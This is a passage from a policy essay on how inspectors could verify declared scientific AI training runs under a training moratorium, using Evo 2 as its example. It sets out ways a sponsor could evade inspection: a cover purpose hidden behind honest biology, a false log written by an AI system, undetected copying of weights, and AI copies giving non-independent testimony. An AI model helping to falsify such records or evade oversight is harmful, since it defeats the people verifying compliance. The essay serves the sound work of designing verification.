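Several innocent causes could explain the gap. Chips rarely reach their best speed in a long run, and large runs break down and restart. The published estimate leaves out the extra work of processing very long sequences, and Arc does not say that all the chips were busy the whole time. The two smaller models and four design tests explain little, since they add only about 7% to the computation. An inspector who had only the press release and the paper could not tell how much of the gap each cause explains, so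 she would need the bills and the log.

### The whaling test

Suppose the biomedical institute applies to train a model as large as Evo 2. An inspector could use the reasonableness test from the whaling case, comparing the run's design and conduct with its stated aims.

She would start with the scale of the run. Nobody knows how much computation a biology model needs, whereas Iraq's hospitals had a known annual need for growth media. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* estimates that Evo 2 took about 150 times as much computation as AlphaFold, a model of protein structure, so earlier models would have been a poor guide. The amount of data is easier to justify. Evo 2's 9.3 trillion training tokens are slightly more than one pass through the 8.84 trillion letters its developers had collected.

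Evo 2's developers wanted a general model of all life, an aim broad enough to justify one of almost any size. The institute wants only to predict which human mutations cause disease, so it should explain why it needs DNA from bacteria and algae. A good reason, which should already be in the plan, is that DNA letters that evolution has preserved across many species are usually important, so changing them is more likely to do harm.

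The next question is whether the institute considered a smaller run. Suppose, with invented figures, that its 1-billion-weight model classifies 84% of known mutations correctly and its 7-billion-weight model 90%, and that it expects 91% from the large one. The large run would take about 24 times as much computation as the medium one to gain one percentage point. That gain might be worth it for patients with rare diseases, but the institute would have to make that case. Brixi and colleagues did find benefits from size. For example, their largest model was more sensitive than the medium one to deletions in two classes of small RNA genes. The team has since released a version with half as many weights that it says performs about as well, though it may have needed the larger model to develop the smaller one.

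Before the main run, Evo 2's developers also trained medium-sized models to test four arrangements of the models' internal layers (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale*). They compared the designs by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next letter. Guessing at random among the four letters of DNA gives a perplexity of 4. The standard design scored 3.09 and the best new one 2.83. These tests are good evidence of careful engineering, but they don't show how large a model the biology requires.

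Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas work well in small experiments but poorly in large ones, so an honest institute may be unable to prove in advance that it needs a large run. For the same reason, a large biology run would be useful to someone secretly testing whether a general training method works at scale.

Once training starts, the inspector can compare the work with the plan. Honest teams also change their plans, but can usually say why. Evo 2's developers taught the medium model to handle longer and longer sequences in six stages. This went well, so they used only three stages for the large model and gave it twice as much data. They also changed the data mixture after finding that training on long stretches of raw genome, most of which does not code for proteins, gave poor results. If the institute added ordinary text and computer code halfway through, the inspector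 would look for a similar record of a problem that the additions were meant to solve.

An end date matters more for the weights than for the training run, because the run stops after a set number of steps but somebody can train the weights further years later. Arc's own researchers trained Evo 2 further on thousands of genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. The institute's plan should therefore state who may have the weights, who may train them further, and when the institute's permission to keep them expires.

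Finally, the inspector would ask who else uses the results. Downloads are weak evidence because they do not show what people did with the model, so independent studies are better. Arc Institute describes one group that used Evo 2 to study the risk of Alzheimer's disease and another that tested it on farm animals. Arc's own researchers also made 285 of the viruses Evo 2 designed, and 16 worked.

Outside users may also discover abilities the developers did not declare. One group found that Evo 2 can learn a task from a few examples in its input, and does so better than language models of similar size. Researchers had associated this ability with models of human language. Evo 2 cannot hold a conversation, but a biologist who declared that her model had no general abilities could be wrong without knowing it.

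### Interviews and outside records

The three people who ran Evo 2's main training would know things that 49 other authors might not. The inspector would interview the equivalent engineers at the institute separately, before they could compare notes, and ask about specific changes made during training. Evo 2's paper, for example, reports that developers marked repetitive DNA with lower-case letters for the first 3 trillion tokens, then stopped. An engineer who had worked on such a run could probably say who proposed the change and what happened to the test scores afterwards. The inspector could then check the answers against the log for that week.

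She would ask the geneticists different questions, such as which predictions they are waiting for and what they will do if the model gets them wrong. If none of them has seen a test result for months, biology may not be the run's main purpose.

Meanwhile, she would request records directly from the cloud company, the funders and the hospitals. Suppose the institute declares six weeks on 2,048 chips, but the cloud company's bill shows ten weeks. Two engineers independently mention a failed start that wasted two weeks, and the log records it. That leaves two weeks unexplained, in which the chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, more than the whole declared run. The director says he lent the time to a partner. The inspector can then ask who the partner is, and the partner should have an invoice, a contract or at least some emails about the loan.

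Technical checks on the data, code and finished weights would run alongside this work and could confirm what the institute had trained and how much computation it had used.

### Poor records and good cover

Two applicants would give the inspector particular trouble. The first is an honest company with poor records, and it would fail much of the whaling test. Its founder chose 40 billion weights because that was what the chips could handle, but nobody wrote down why. Staff discussed experiments in a chat program that deletes messages after 90 days. The company plans to sell its predictions, so it publishes little and does not want competitors to see its data.

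Even if the company has no records, its cloud provider keeps bills and the hospitals have contracts for the data. The company can also repeat its missing experiments more easily than Japan could have repeated its research. A design test like those for Evo 2 takes about 0.7% of the computation of the main run, so the inspectorate could have the company train models of several sizes under supervision and see whether the accuracy is still rising.

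Secrecy is harder to handle than bad record-keeping. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that an agreement could presume a violation when someone refuses to cooperate, or make refusal itself a violation. Either rule would be fair to the company only if inspectors could look at its secrets without leaking them.

The second difficult applicant is an institute that keeps excellent records but whose run has a second purpose. Evo 2 shows how one run can serve two purposes, and its developers were open about both. They needed a design that could read a million letters of DNA at once, and the one they produced trains 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as a well-optimised version of the standard design. Ku and colleagues present it as a design for language models in general. One of them, Michael Poli, works for the AI company Liquid AI, and another, Greg Brockman, is a co-founder of OpenAI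 who spent part of a sabbatical on the project.

A sponsor who wanted only the faster design could have paid for the same biology, with the same plan, log and outside users. The inspector might find a clue in who received the reports on training speed, or in speed tests that continued after the biologists had what they needed. Neither clue would be conclusive, because biologists with a limited budget also care about speed.

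The whaling test is a poor guide here. The International Court of Justice accepted that officials may have other motives, as long as the research alone justifies the number of whales killed. That makes sense for whaling, because another motive does no harm unless it leads to more deaths. Under a training moratorium, a second use of the run could itself be the harm, because the sponsor could learn how to train a banned model even if the run was no larger than the biology research required.

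The draft treaty's list of approved training methods would help here, but it might have barred Evo 2's developers from using their new design. The standard design is slower and would have needed much more computing power to process their million-letter sequences.

### If five declarations in a hundred were false

An inspectorate would review many declarations, most of them probably honest. Suppose, for illustration, that developers declare 100 scientific runs, 5 of them falsely, and that the review flags 80% of the false declarations and 20% of the honest ones.

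| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False declarations | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Honest declarations | 19 | 76 | 95 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The review catches four of the five false declarations, but 19 of its 23 flags are wrong. A flag lowers the odds that a declaration is honest from 19:1 to 4.75:1, so a flagged applicant is still probably telling the truth. The National Research Council described the same problem with using polygraphs to screen employees for spies. If 20 of the 100 declarations were false, 16 of the review's 32 flags would be wrong.

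Refusing every flagged organisation would therefore stop 19 honest projects to stop four falsely declared ones. The inspectorate could instead use flags to decide where to look harder. Suppose it interviews staff separately at the 23 flagged organisations and obtains records from their suppliers, and this second check confirms the suspicion for 75% of the false declarations and 10% of the honest ones. Three false declarations and about two honest ones would remain under suspicion. Each of the two checks would have missed one false declaration.

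This works only if the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If both penalise missing paperwork, the honest company with the deleted messages will fail twice. The 80% may also be too high for a good cover programme. If all five false declarations came from institutes with real biologists and full records, the review might flag them no more often than honest ones. It would then catch one of the five, and a flag would not help distinguish false declarations from honest ones.

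### How AI training differs from weapons work

A training run leaves files, whereas weapons programmes leave physical traces that inspectors can check. Inspectors in Iraq could count drums of growth media, and the IAEA could measure uranium that had been under seal for almost 20 years. The institute could easily keep a complete record of every training step, which no weapons laboratory ever did, but it could also have an AI system write a false log with thousands of consistent entries. Copying the weights to another building removes nothing from the first one, so an inventory there would not reveal the copying.

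Fewer people need to know about a violation in an AI training run than in a bioweapons program. Biopreparat needed thousands of workers to produce and test its agents, while three people ran Evo 2's main training. If each person who knew of a violation had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report from three people would be about 3%.

AI systems are taking over more of the work, which leaves fewer human witnesses. Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. If an inspector interviews three copies of the AI system that managed the run, their agreement will not be independent corroboration, because they are the same system reading the same log.

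The last difference is timing, because an inspector who wants to judge a run by its scientific output may have to wait until long after the weights exist. Arc released Evo 2's weights in February 2025. That April, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* objected that nobody had made any of the genomes Evo 2 had generated and tested them in living cells. It also suggested that some of the tests might only measure how well the model reproduced sequences similar to its training data. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, on 4 March 2026, more than a year after the release. An inspector in April 2025 would have found much weaker evidence of useful results than she would find now, although the project was just as honest then.

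By the time the paper appeared, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times. This use is among the best evidence that Evo 2 serves science, but it also means nobody could have recalled the weights if other evidence had shown otherwise. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, and confirmed that the model handled those viruses poorly. They warn that further training might get around this precaution, and anyone with a copy of the weights can try this.

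An inspectorate could respond by giving permission in steps. The institute would file its plan before training and show inspectors its small tests before starting the large run. It would then keep the weights in the monitored data centre while an outside laboratory tested the model's predictions there. Waiting for journal publication would have kept Evo 2 from other scientists for a year, but a few months of supervised testing might be enough to show whether anyone wanted the results.
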